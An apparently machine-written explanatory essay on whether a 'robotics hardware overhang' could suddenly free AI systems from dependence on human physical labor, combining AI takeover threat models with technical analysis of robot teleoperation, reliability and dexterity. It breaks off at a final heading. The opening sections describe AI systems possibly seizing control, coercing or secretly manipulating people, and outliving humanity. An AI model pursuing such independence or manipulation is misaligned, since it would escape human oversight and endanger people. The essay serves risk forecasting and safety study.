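# Robotics hardware overhang: how better software could suddenly end AI's dependence on human physical labor

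## The need for human hands and the idea of a hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing hardware that could do far more with better software. People who study the future of AI first used the term for computers, but it fits robots too. If many robots already in place are physically capable of more than their software allows, one software advance might quickly give AI systems a large supply of physical labor. AI systems still depend on people to build, run and repair the physical infrastructure that keeps them going, which limits what they could do against people's wishes. A robotics hardware overhang is one way this dependence might end abruptly.

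### What people still do for AI

A large AI model runs on chips in a data center, where technicians replace failed parts and maintain the cooling. Plant operators and line crews keep the electricity running. Factory workers make replacement chips, using materials that miners dig up. At almost every step, somebody has to pick something up, open it or bolt it down. This need for manual work creates the physical-labor bottleneck, which limits AI systems and anyone using them.

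*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, treats this bottleneck as a real restraint on an AI system that might act against people. An AI system with any long-term goal has a reason to keep its maintenance workers alive and working, because it would undermine its own survival if it killed them or drove them off. People can also refuse to take part. Physical harm today mostly depends on human action, and the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. A small group hoping to seize power with an AI's help would face the same difficulty, since it would still need drivers, electricians and soldiers.

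The restraint has gaps. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that an AI without a body could still be dangerous because it could recruit human allies, earn money to pay for what it needs, or operate robots remotely. Karnofsky also expects people to give AI systems control of large numbers of robots without being tricked into it, because doing so is profitable. The restraint would also fail if an AI system did not care about surviving after its victims were dead.

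### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a test for when AI would no longer depend on human labor. It applies to a set of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain that industry. The AIs are self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

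To keep running, a self-sufficient population of AIs would have to direct robots that repair and eventually replace the power system and the buildings around the chips. To grow, the AIs could at first run more copies on the same hardware by making their code more efficient, but at some point they would need new hardware. With today's technology, that means mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers from it, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and constructing new buildings and power sources. Over a longer period, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with pollution from their own industry and rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly could not do all this in early 2026, but thought a self-sufficient population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

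Whether an AI system meets the definition also depends on what people have built. A system might be able to run power plants through robots and still fail the test, because people had kept doing that work themselves and there were too few robots. If the people then vanished, the AI might not manage to build the robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects any such delay to be short, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years. In a hardware overhang, by contrast, the machines already exist and the software is missing, so nobody has to wait for machines once the software arrives.

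Self-sufficiency matters most directly to the risk of human extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would not survive either. But Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and keep control of it, while people still did key physical jobs for them. They might also coerce or manipulate people into building the missing infrastructure, perhaps in secret. Weaker milestones may therefore matter sooner, and Cotra warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. These milestones are harder to define. For example, "AI systems could take over if they worked together" leaves open what counts as taking over. But some are fairly concrete. The Coefficient Giving note suggests that robots able to attack world leaders, or to run a biology laboratory unaided, could already be catastrophic, even if they fell far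 short of a robot army.

### The overhang in computing

The research group AI Impacts gives the usual definition in *Hardware overhang*. An overhang exists if, when somebody finishes the software for a powerful AI system, the world already has enough computers to run many such systems. The number of systems could then grow from one to many almost at once. If suitable hardware is still expensive when the software is finished, powerful AI stays rare for a time.

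The idea goes back at least to 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described how it could lead to a sudden takeover in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. In their scenario, computing power keeps doubling, but the algorithms for general intelligence are so hard to find that computing is cheap and plentiful by the time somebody finds them. Copies of the new AI then spread across the existing machines, and soon there are more AIs than people. Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave this as one of two reasons why control might pass to machines suddenly, the other being AI that improves itself.

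Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, considers what this would mean for safety. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a larger overhang leaves less opportunity to respond during the transition and less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI can reach. It also gives small projects a better chance, and Bostrom expects these to be less careful. The overhang in computing can be very large, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) estimates that the hardware that trained a human-level system could run millions of copies of it at once.

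One objection to the computing version also applies to robots. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, another instalment of the reading group, a participant asks why such a useful resource would still be unused. Developers on their way to human-level AI would presumably use every source of improvement, including cheap hardware. A reply is that the ability to use the resource might come in a jump, but then the jump needs explaining. For robots, the unused capacity at least has a simple explanation. A factory buys an arm to weld, and the arm pays for itself by welding, whether or not it could do other tasks under better control.

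"Overhang" has a second common meaning, related to pauses in AI development, which Jeffrey Heninger describes in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). Suppose governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban. Chips would have kept improving, so developers could immediately train much larger models than before, and several years of progress might arrive in a rush. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, points out that this happens only if the restriction ends suddenly (or developers evade it) and if developers can catch up to where they would otherwise have been. They may not catch up, since they learn from each training run how to do the next.

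This kind of overhang became an argument against slowing down. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping AI close to the limit of the available hardware so that no backlog builds up. The online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies, under the heading *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which is how to create a backlog. A robotics overhang doesn't require a pause. It will form if robot bodies get ahead of the software, even if robot makers and AI developers are all working as fast as they like.

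### From chips to robots

A server can run almost any program, and copies of an AI on different servers can do the same work. Robots are not interchangeable in this way, because their bodies limit what they can do. A robot vacuum cleaner cannot change a fuse, however good its software is. An overhang of robots therefore depends on the kinds of robots that exist as well as their number, and on who or what controls them now.

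A scripted robot, such as a welding arm in a car factory, repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. The investment firm Activant Capital traces the type to Unimate, the first industrial robot, which did die casting at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. For decades afterwards, each factory robot was programmed for a single task and kept inside a safety cage, and every new use took a full engineering effort.

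In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance and supplies the perception and judgment. Police use bomb-disposal robots this way, with an officer behind the cordon watching through the robot's cameras and moving its arm.

An autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts without a person steering it. Robot vacuum cleaners do this within a very narrow range, as do the robots that bring deliveries to guests' rooms in Chinese hotels. *AI does not mean the robots are coming*, a Financial Times column, gives both examples and calls this limited, controlled autonomy the easiest kind to achieve. The column predicts that AI will make existing robots gradually more useful, which is the natural alternative to a sudden jump.

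These are types of control, and the same arm could in principle work under any of them, which is why a robotics overhang is conceivable. It is also why teleoperation is useful evidence. If a robot can do a job under a skilled person's control, its body is good enough for that job, even if its own software isn't. If an AI system took the operator's place, the robot would become autonomous without any change to its motors or joints.

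### The argument in five premises

Carried over to robots, the overhang argument needs five things to be true.

1. Many robots already exist.
2. Their bodies can do more than their present software allows.
3. One software advance could serve many of them.
4. The new software could reach them quickly.
5. There are enough of them to matter.

Because the premises multiply, the overhang could be much smaller than the total number of robots. If there were a million suitable robots but only one in ten could take the new software, the overhang would be a hundred thousand robots. It would be smaller still if the software unlocked only half of the tasks in question. The fourth premise makes the change abrupt. Without it, the same robots might still take over the same work, but over years, and people could see it happening.

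Various people have proposed parts of this idea, mostly for other purposes. According to an essay for investors published by Colossus, only two kinds of robot, industrial arms and vacuum cleaners, have reached broad commercial use. The 2026 Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes smaller groups of robots whose work is closer to what AI depends on: commercial robots that lay bricks, frame houses and move heavy items, and others that clean solar panels and maintain wind turbines.

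The second premise has the most explicit support. According to the Colossus essay, US companies bringing robots to new markets raised $26 billion in venture funding in a decade but made little progress beyond pilot tests. Most of them concentrated on hardware, and the essay concludes that the bottleneck is software. Analysts at ABI Research likewise find, in *Humanoids Continue to Awe, but Struggle to Create Value*, that basic software has not kept pace with humanoid hardware. For example, robots still get lost when they rely on software to map their surroundings and track their own position. But the analysts do not think that more computing power for training will produce markedly more capable robots. Their view therefore supports the claim that software lags behind hardware, but gives little reason to expect it to catch up suddenly.

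The important change for the third premise is the use of general AI models in place of code written for one machine. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for the capability a model gains from being connected to sensors and motors. It describes such models as a possible "brain" for general-purpose robots, able to take on new tasks without specific retraining. Some direct evidence comes from *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, in which Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave nine general-purpose models control of real robotic arms on six manipulation tasks. The models issued commands such as where the arm's gripper should go next. They could steer the arms through a variety of tasks, but not yet precisely or efficiently enough to finish within a practical number of actions.

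Speed gets less attention. In the computing version it follows almost automatically, because copying a program onto another server is easy. For physical industry, the closest statement is Cotra's remark that if the last capabilities for self-sufficiency take several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the AI supply chain, and it will be quick to slot in the newest ones. On whether there are enough robots, Karnofsky expects "large numbers" under AI control but doesn't specify how many, and Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee have debated how much human labor robots would have to replace.

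No published work seems to put all five premises together. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's "industrial explosion" is a similar idea, but it concerns robots that do not exist yet, with automated factories building more factories and robots assembling more robots. Coefficient Giving comes closest to the overhang idea in its note, where it asks how plausible it is that progress in AI could bring sudden progress in robotics. It leaves the question open, and reports that almost nobody is using what robotics researchers know about capabilities, data and hardware to work out the implications for AI self-sufficiency.

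## How a software advance could turn idle capability into a sudden jump in labor

The simple model below shows how the five premises combine and which of them could make the change sudden. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates.

### A simple model of robot labor

Take some set of tasks that matters, such as the manual work of keeping data centers and power plants running. The labor L that robots could supply on those tasks is a sum over the types of robot:

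L = Σ N × A × V × min(H, S)

For each type of robot:

- N is the installed base, meaning all the robots that makers have delivered and that still work.
- A is the share of them that somebody (the maker, the owner, an AI system or an intruder) can command over a network.
- V is the number of human-equivalents that one robot supplies on tasks it can do. One human-equivalent is the work that one full-time person would do on the same tasks.
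- H is the physical ceiling, the share of the tasks that the robot's body could do if its control were as good as a skilled person's.
- S is the share of the tasks that the software can do.

The formula uses min(H, S), the smaller of H and S, because a task needs both an adequate body and adequate software. When S is below H, the overhang is the labor lost to that gap, which equals N × A × V × (H − S).

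Suppose there are one million robots of a single type, and an AI system could command 60% of them. Each works three times as many hours as a full-time person but at a quarter of the speed, so V is 0.75. If they could do every task in the set, they would supply 450,000 human-equivalents. Suppose, though, that their hardware is capable of half of the tasks, but their software can do only 5%. They then supply 22,500 human-equivalents. If better software raises S from 0.05 to 0.5, they supply 225,000 with no new robots.

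With a physical ceiling of 0.1, the same software advance gives only 45,000. Labor doubles instead of growing tenfold, and further software progress adds nothing until someone builds better robot hardware.

Much of the disagreement about robots is about this ceiling. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra leans towards thinking humanoid robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies. If AI became good enough to run today's bodies, Cotra says, it "may actually have many bodies to operate". Lee doubts that today's bodies are good enough. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* sides with Lee, arguing that even the best possible software would unlock only some human tasks because robot hands are weak and have little sense of touch. A reader replies in a comment on the article that people learn to pilot an unfamiliar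 teleoperated robot within hours, so a very capable AI should manage it too. That is a good reason to expect S to reach H eventually, but it doesn't show how high H is.

The size of the installed base matters just as much. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes the case without an installed base, where producing millions of humanoid robots still takes years after somebody develops perfect ones. Labor then grows only as fast as factories can build more robots.

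The value of V in the example may be too high. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026), the startup Physical Intelligence got robots to do ten household tasks, but the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them. At a tenth of human speed, V falls to 0.3 and the 225,000 human-equivalents become 90,000. Long hours also wear machines out. One commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* calculates that a car running 20 hours a day would need about 22 times as much maintenance as the average American car. If people do the equivalent repairs on robots, their labor should be subtracted from the total.

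But better software could also make robots faster. If one advance raised V from 0.3 to 0.75 and S from 0.05 to 0.5, labor would jump from 9,000 human-equivalents to 225,000, a 25-fold increase.

### When the smaller number misleads

Taking the smaller of H and S gives the right answer only if the two sets of tasks overlap as much as possible. The body and the software might each be capable of half the tasks, but not the same half. The software might be good at delicate assembly, for instance, while the robot has strong arms and crude grippers. If the two sets were unrelated, the robot could do only a quarter of the tasks, and the example would give 112,500 human-equivalents instead of 225,000. In practice the overlap is probably large, because developers train robot software on existing bodies.

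The rule can also give too low a figure, because H depends on what a skilled person could get the robot to do, and an AI system might eventually be better than any person at working around a bad robot hand. Another commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* suggests that clumsy, slow robots could often do the job if the software were smart enough to find a way.

A more serious problem is that automating a share of tasks doesn't eliminate the need for the same share of workers. Lee argues that for many jobs a robot could do 99% of the work and a person would still have to be there for the remaining 1%. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Robots could therefore supply 225,000 human-equivalents of labor and still leave AI systems dependent on people almost everywhere. L measures how much work robots could do, but ending the physical-labor bottleneck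 would take more than that.

### How steady progress can become suddenly useful

Robot labor could jump without a single dramatic software breakthrough, because most jobs are chains of steps, and a robot that fails at one step may fail at the whole job. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a robot completes a 20-step job only 36% of the time, but at 99.5% it completes the job 90% of the time. An improvement of 4.5 percentage points per step can therefore turn a robot that usually fails into one that is potentially useful.

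| Success per step | Success on a 20-step job | Length of job with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 90% | about 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If each step succeeds with probability p and the whole job must succeed with probability s, the job can have at most ln(s)/ln(p) steps. When errors are already rare, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the longest feasible job about ten times as long.

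The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that failures are independent, and that nobody corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that language models break these assumptions. When models kept a simple running sum, with all the information they needed, their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though models that reasoned before answering avoided this effect.

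Robots can do worse on long tasks than their success rates on single skills predict, because one step can leave the robot badly placed for the next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, tested a robot model that succeeded on 80% of single skills in simulation. Multiplying success rates predicted that it would complete 41% of a set of longer kitchen tasks, but it completed 19%. Often the robot drove to the right part of the kitchen but stopped where its arm could not easily reach the object. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) reports a similar problem with a humanoid that had to walk through a door and then go to an object. The robot sometimes came out of the doorway facing the wrong way and could not see the object.

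Retries can make a robot much more reliable without improving its basic skill. *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) calculates that a robot allowed three attempts at a step will complete it with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is its chance of success per attempt. A robot with 95% reliability per attempt would then complete the 20-step job 99.75% of the time. This works only if the robot notices its failures and they do no lasting damage. It can try again after dropping a screw, but probably not after dropping a silicon wafer. One unreliable step can also make the whole job likely to fail. In the same paper, a robot had a 30% chance per attempt of inserting a strawberry. Even with retries, its estimated success on the whole job was about 34% with two strawberries and would fall to about 6% with six.

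Wang and colleagues added software around a robot model without changing the model itself. They gave the system examples of how to order the steps, a visual memory, and tools for correcting the position of the base and the gripper. Success on simulated tasks rose from 19% to 47%, and on a real two-armed robot it rose from 5 of 20 trials to 13 of 20. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of long robot tasks, adding high-level planning roughly tripled success on tasks with several parts. The overhang argument depends on gains like these, but a robot that fails a third of the time still needs somebody watching it, and Wang and colleagues had trained the real robot on hundreds of demonstrations of the two tasks they tested.

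How sudden the change looks depends on how long the last few percentage points of reliability take. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates from scaling laws for language models that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By the same formula, going from 95% to 99.5%, a tenfold cut in errors, would take about three million times as much. Robots may follow a different law, but this suggests that the improvement would have to come mostly from better methods, better data or recovery from mistakes rather than larger training runs. Progress of that kind is hard to predict. Lee recalls that the self-driving company Waymo handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could say how long 99.99% would take.

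### What would keep the change gradual

Jobs differ in length, so they would not all become feasible together. If owners want a 90% success rate, a five-step job needs about 97.9% reliability per step, a 20-step job 99.5% and a 100-step job 99.9%. If the error rate halved every year, robots would become good enough for the 20-step job two years after the five-step job, and for the 100-step job a little over two years after that. S would jump only if many important jobs had similar requirements, or if one advance removed a weakness that limited robots in all of them.

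Today developers mostly teach robots one task at a time. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that needed training for every new item, though its maker said the training took only five minutes. In August 2026 the startup Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration. Learning this fast would make gains less piecemeal, but someone would still have to choose and demonstrate each task.

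Variation in hardware also makes the jump smaller. If half of the million robots in the example had a physical ceiling of 0.5 and half had a ceiling of 0.1, the software advance would raise labor to 135,000 human-equivalents instead of 225,000. Real robots vary much more than this, and those with the best hardware may be the rarest.

Finally, owners may be slow to use what their robots can do. In McKinsey's *From demos to deployment*, General Motors' director of robotics strategy, Mikell Taylor, says that car factories are now ready for many technologies that have existed for ten years, while newer AI for robots has a long way to go. A roboticist in the same article expects companies to add AI to existing automation bit by bit. This is good evidence that commercial use will grow gradually, but weaker evidence against an overhang, because a robot whose owner doesn't yet trust the new software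 is still physically capable of the work. Slow adoption could increase the idle capacity if somebody other than the owner can command the robot.

### Chess programs on old computers

Chess offers a rare measurement of how much unused capability old hardware contained. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a blogger called hippke asked how little computing power a modern program would have needed to play at Kasparov's level. The blogger limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a strong program of the late 2010s, could search in each game, ran 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs, and matched the results to the speeds of old processors. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating with the power of an ordinary desktop processor from 1994.

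A year later, hippke repeated the work with better speed measurements in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). This time Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on home computers from 1997, but contemporary PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006. The overhang was therefore about ten years at most.

So better software can get far more out of the same machine, but in chess it didn't produce a sudden jump. The ratings of PC programs climbed fairly steadily as programmers improved their methods and computers got faster. People gradually made use of capability the machines already had.

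The experiment also shows that good software could not make up for the lack of computing power on the slowest machines. Cutting Stockfish's search by a factor of about 250 lowered its rating by 500 points, but a further factor of 16 lowered it by another 900. *Measuring hardware overhang* adds that chess programs based on neural networks ran less well on old machines than Stockfish did, and that some old computers lack the memory to run them at all. Similarly, a robot arm with capable motors may have an onboard computer too weak for a modern AI model. Chess also has no equivalent of a weak gripper or a worn joint, so the experiment can't show how much a robot's physical parts would limit what better software could do.

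### The search for other overhangs

In a 2023 study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked much more widely and found no good examples of overhang. Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database with 135 entries and 21 case studies, for a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid growth back to the old trend.

The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite returning to the old trend. In the comments on the AI Impacts study, a reader proposed the growth of the US Navy after the treaty limits of the 1920s and 1930s ended as another case. Heninger replied that the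 figures were unreliable and that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

The result is good evidence against expecting rapid catch-up after a pause in AI development. It applies less directly to robots, because nobody has banned robot software. If the software lags behind the hardware, it lags because it is hard to write, and Heninger excluded pauses with technical causes.

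Two of the cases Heninger set aside are closer to the robot argument. Progress in optical cables slowed and then caught up quickly, because one new generation of cable needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators also progressed slowly at times, until physicists found new designs. Robot software might advance the way the cables did if useful work needs planning, precise movement and recovery from mistakes all at once, since S would stay low until the last of them was good enough. But two cases are weak evidence of how common such jumps are, and Heninger found that sudden jumps in technology more often follow accelerating growth than a pause.

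One of Heninger's explanations for the lack of overhangs does apply to robots. If a technology stalls, people buy less of what goes into it, so the unused stock never builds up. Jet engines were an exception because airlines and air forces wanted them whether or not anybody raced cars. Robot bodies will pile up ahead of their software only if people have some other reason to buy them. Buyers clearly have such a reason for welding arms and other factory robots. Demand for humanoids comes more from research, shows and buyers who expect the software to improve, and those buyers may stop buying if it doesn't.

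## What existing robot bodies can physically do

The obvious way to estimate the physical ceiling, H, is to have a skilled person steer the robot and see which jobs it can do. In an older forum discussion, *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one participant points out that remote-controlled robots can already fold sheets, move boxes and get around a cluttered room, and concludes that software that could steer them as well as a person does would make robots hugely profitable. Another participant thinks affordable robots are fragile and slow and need a lot of maintenance. Both could be right, because a robot may be able to do a job once but not every day for a year.

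### Remote control from the 1940s to NEO

People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have since used remotely controlled submersibles to build underwater structures and robot arms to perform surgery. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, concludes from this record in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation. He adds that remote control was worth the trouble only where a person couldn't be present. The record shows that machines can do skilled work under good control, but it covers only a few specialized jobs.

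General-purpose robots for the home came much later. The open-source ALOHA platform, which researchers put on wheels in 2024, has two arms that copy the movements of a second pair that the operator moves by hand. The best-known example now is NEO, a humanoid from the California company 1X. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested it in October 2025, an operator in a virtual-reality headset steered it through loading a dishwasher, fetching a bottle from the fridge and folding laundry. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes her account, in which NEO nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt. According to Fortune (2026), it can carry about 55 pounds (25 kg) and runs for four hours on a charge. A year after Stern's test, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian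 technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as on sale for $20,000 but still controlled by an operator in a headset.

So NEO's body can do light housework, slowly. Legs are no longer the obvious weakness of humanoids in general. In August 2026, humanoids at a competition in Beijing beat human records in the high jump and in races from 100 to 1,500 meters, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026), but factories still had little use for them.

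### Why remote control underestimates the body

When a person operating a robot remotely fails at a task, the cause may be the controls rather than the robot's body. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared people doing ten everyday tasks by hand and through a pair of robot arms. Folding a small towel took 22 seconds by hand. Operators controlling the arms through a virtual-reality interface took 234 seconds and succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts. Across the ten tasks, the VR operators took about 6 to 17 times as long as people working by hand and failed nearly a quarter of the time.

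The same arms did much better with better controls. Operators held a copy of each arm, which passed on the forces the robot met and resisted movements that software rated as likely to fail. The success rate rose to over 98%, and the towel task took 157 seconds. The VR results had understated what the arms could do.

Bad controls can completely hide what a robot is able to do. In *DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten beginners tried to type "bot" on a keyboard with a robot arm and hand. Nobody succeeded when a camera tracked the operator's arm, but 32% of attempts worked with a handheld tracking device, and 71% worked when the operator gripped the robot's arm by a handle and moved it directly. Because the operator's own muscles move the arm in the last method, that result shows that the robot's hand can type, but not that the arm's motors could position the hand well enough.

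Practice makes a large difference too. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), beginners inserted a gear in 28% of attempts and experienced operators in 80%, with the same robot and controls. Operators also usually can't feel what the robot touches. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) gave nine operators feedback on how hard the robot's fingers were pressing, and success rates rose by 2 to 16 percentage points across all six tasks. Distance adds a delay between what the robot does and what the operator sees.

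Some of the slowness may persist however good the operator is. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), an experiment with eye-surgery instruments, people using a robot took 111 seconds on a task that took 37 by hand, and they moved the instrument's tip at a quarter of the speed. Practice narrowed the gap in completion time but did not detectably change the tip's speed.

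Operators also struggle to make a robot hand turn an object within its fingers, but *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) reports that a learned controller could do this reliably. For all these reasons, success under remote control gives only a lower bound on what the body can do.

A staged video gives a lower bound on what the robot's body can do at least once. A company can film twenty attempts and publish the best one, and a two-minute video can't show whether a finger joint will last a month. The video can therefore be decent evidence about H but almost worthless for estimating V, the amount of work one robot would supply.

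### Binder's count of the tasks in industry

Individual demonstrations don't show how much of the work that matters such bodies could do. Binder tried to estimate this in July 2026, in Part 5 of a series on the "AI industrial explosion", which Forethought also discussed with Binder in an interview. Binder considered whether people would know what robots to build if AI could already do every job a person can do remotely.

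Binder imagined an economy that exists only to reproduce itself. To calculate which industries it would need, Binder took US government tables of what each industry buys from every other and replaced the human labor in them with equivalent chips and robots. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate the result. Waiters, doctors and teachers drop out because building more robots doesn't require them. Most of the remaining occupations are heavy-industry trades.

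Binder then split these occupations into tasks using O*NET, a US government database that lists the activities in each job. Binder weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it, then sorted the activities into five categories by what it would take to automate them.

More than half of the labor needs no body, because it consists of tasks that an automated economy could drop and of paperwork, data collection and coordination that a remote worker could handle. Another 6% is operating machines such as cars and cranes, which an AI could do if somebody added sensors to them. Another 8% is perception, such as reading an instrument or inspecting a part, for which fixed sensors or a cheap drone would usually be enough. The remaining 33% requires movement and manual dexterity.

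In Binder's breakdown, about half of this manual third is in factories, 32% is outdoor field work such as construction, and 18% is installation, maintenance and repair. The last group is therefore about 6% of all the labor.

Binder is most confident about factories. Robot arms already exceed human arms in strength and precision, and recordings of teleoperated robots show simple grippers doing a wide range of light handling, but rarely tool use or forceful work. Factories already have machines that do the skilled part of several tasks missing from the recordings, such as starting a screw, taping a bundle or splicing a wire, although a person usually feeds them. The exception is assembling wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and other machines. People still assemble nearly all of them by hand because cables don't hold a fixed shape.

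The remaining manual work on construction sites is mostly coarse and heavy, and Binder thinks engineers could build robots to do it. Binder also expects roughly humanoid robots to manage most repair tasks, based partly on videos like those of NEO, but notes that these videos don't show power tool use, digging or other heavy work.

Binder guesses that a few percent of tasks would be impossible to automate if people had to automate everything today. The hardest are jobs done blind and by feel, such as reaching a connector behind a flange or a fastener inside a cabinet, along with cable routing and the most dexterous handling. A larger share would be possible but awkward to automate, because the equipment was designed for human hands.

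The first half of this analysis takes its worker counts, lists of activities and purchases between industries from government statistics, but the sorting into five categories is Binder's own. Weighting an activity by how many people do it doesn't show how many hours they spend on it. An electrician who fills in a form once a day and pulls cable for six hours counts once toward each activity. The conclusions about what robots could do are entirely judgments. Binder says a rigorous study would grade each construction task separately, which this analysis does not do.

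The analysis also answers a different question from the one an overhang raises. Binder asks what people could build, and an overhang needs bodies that exist. No manufacturer sells a general construction robot, for example, because without software to run it the machine would stand idle. That part of the 33% cannot be in an overhang today, however easy the robot would be to design. (There are also far too few robots of most kinds, as Binder acknowledges.)

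The tasks that resist automation matter more for AI's dependence on people than for economic growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That is a good reason to ignore the last few percent of tasks when forecasting growth, but AI systems would still depend on people to do them. Several of the jobs Binder is least sure robots could do are repairs on existing equipment, which today's data centers and power plants would need to keep running without people.

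### Touch and the human hand

Roboticist Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* sets out the main case that existing robot bodies are physically capable of only limited work. Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories, considers it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do human jobs within decades.

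The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that open and close together, which engineers developed in the mid-1960s. Laboratories have since built many hands with jointed fingers. According to Brooks, none has been strong, robust and durable enough for real industrial use, and none has shown much dexterity beyond the task in its video.

Brooks attributes much of the difference to touch. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. They come in four types, which differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Muscles and tendons also sense force. In an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times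 as long, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. Robots would have to do such work with much less information about touch and force than she had with numb fingertips.

Brooks also doubts that software could learn to compensate for this. AI learned to handle speech, images and text from data that engineers already knew how to record and process. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. A robot that learns from videos of human hands misses most of what those hands felt. Remote control has similar gaps, and Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who lists the usual ones: no feeling of force at the wrist, little control over individual fingers, no sense of touch and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimeters. Folding towels doesn't require the missing abilities, so success at it is weak evidence that a robot could plug in a connector.

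Robot hands have improved since Brooks wrote. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with more than 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, about the number of receptors Brooks gives for a human fingertip. In *NEO's Hands* (2026), 1X announced hands with 25 independent movements each, counting the wrist, and skin that senses pressure and slipping. The company's videos show them using a screwdriver, zipping a jacket and plugging in a USB-C cable. 1X says the hands remove the "hardware ceiling" on what humanoids can do and leave data as the only barrier.

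That description comes from the manufacturer, and the videos have the usual weakness of staged demonstrations. They still count against Brooks's stronger claims, since a hand that plugs in a cable even once is physically capable of doing it. But the better hands are new hardware, so robots already in use with simple grippers won't benefit unless someone fits replacements. According to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, the hands will be on the first NEOs that go to households. 1X puts its capacity for 2026 at 10,000 hands, enough for 5,000 robots.

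### Heat, batteries and wear

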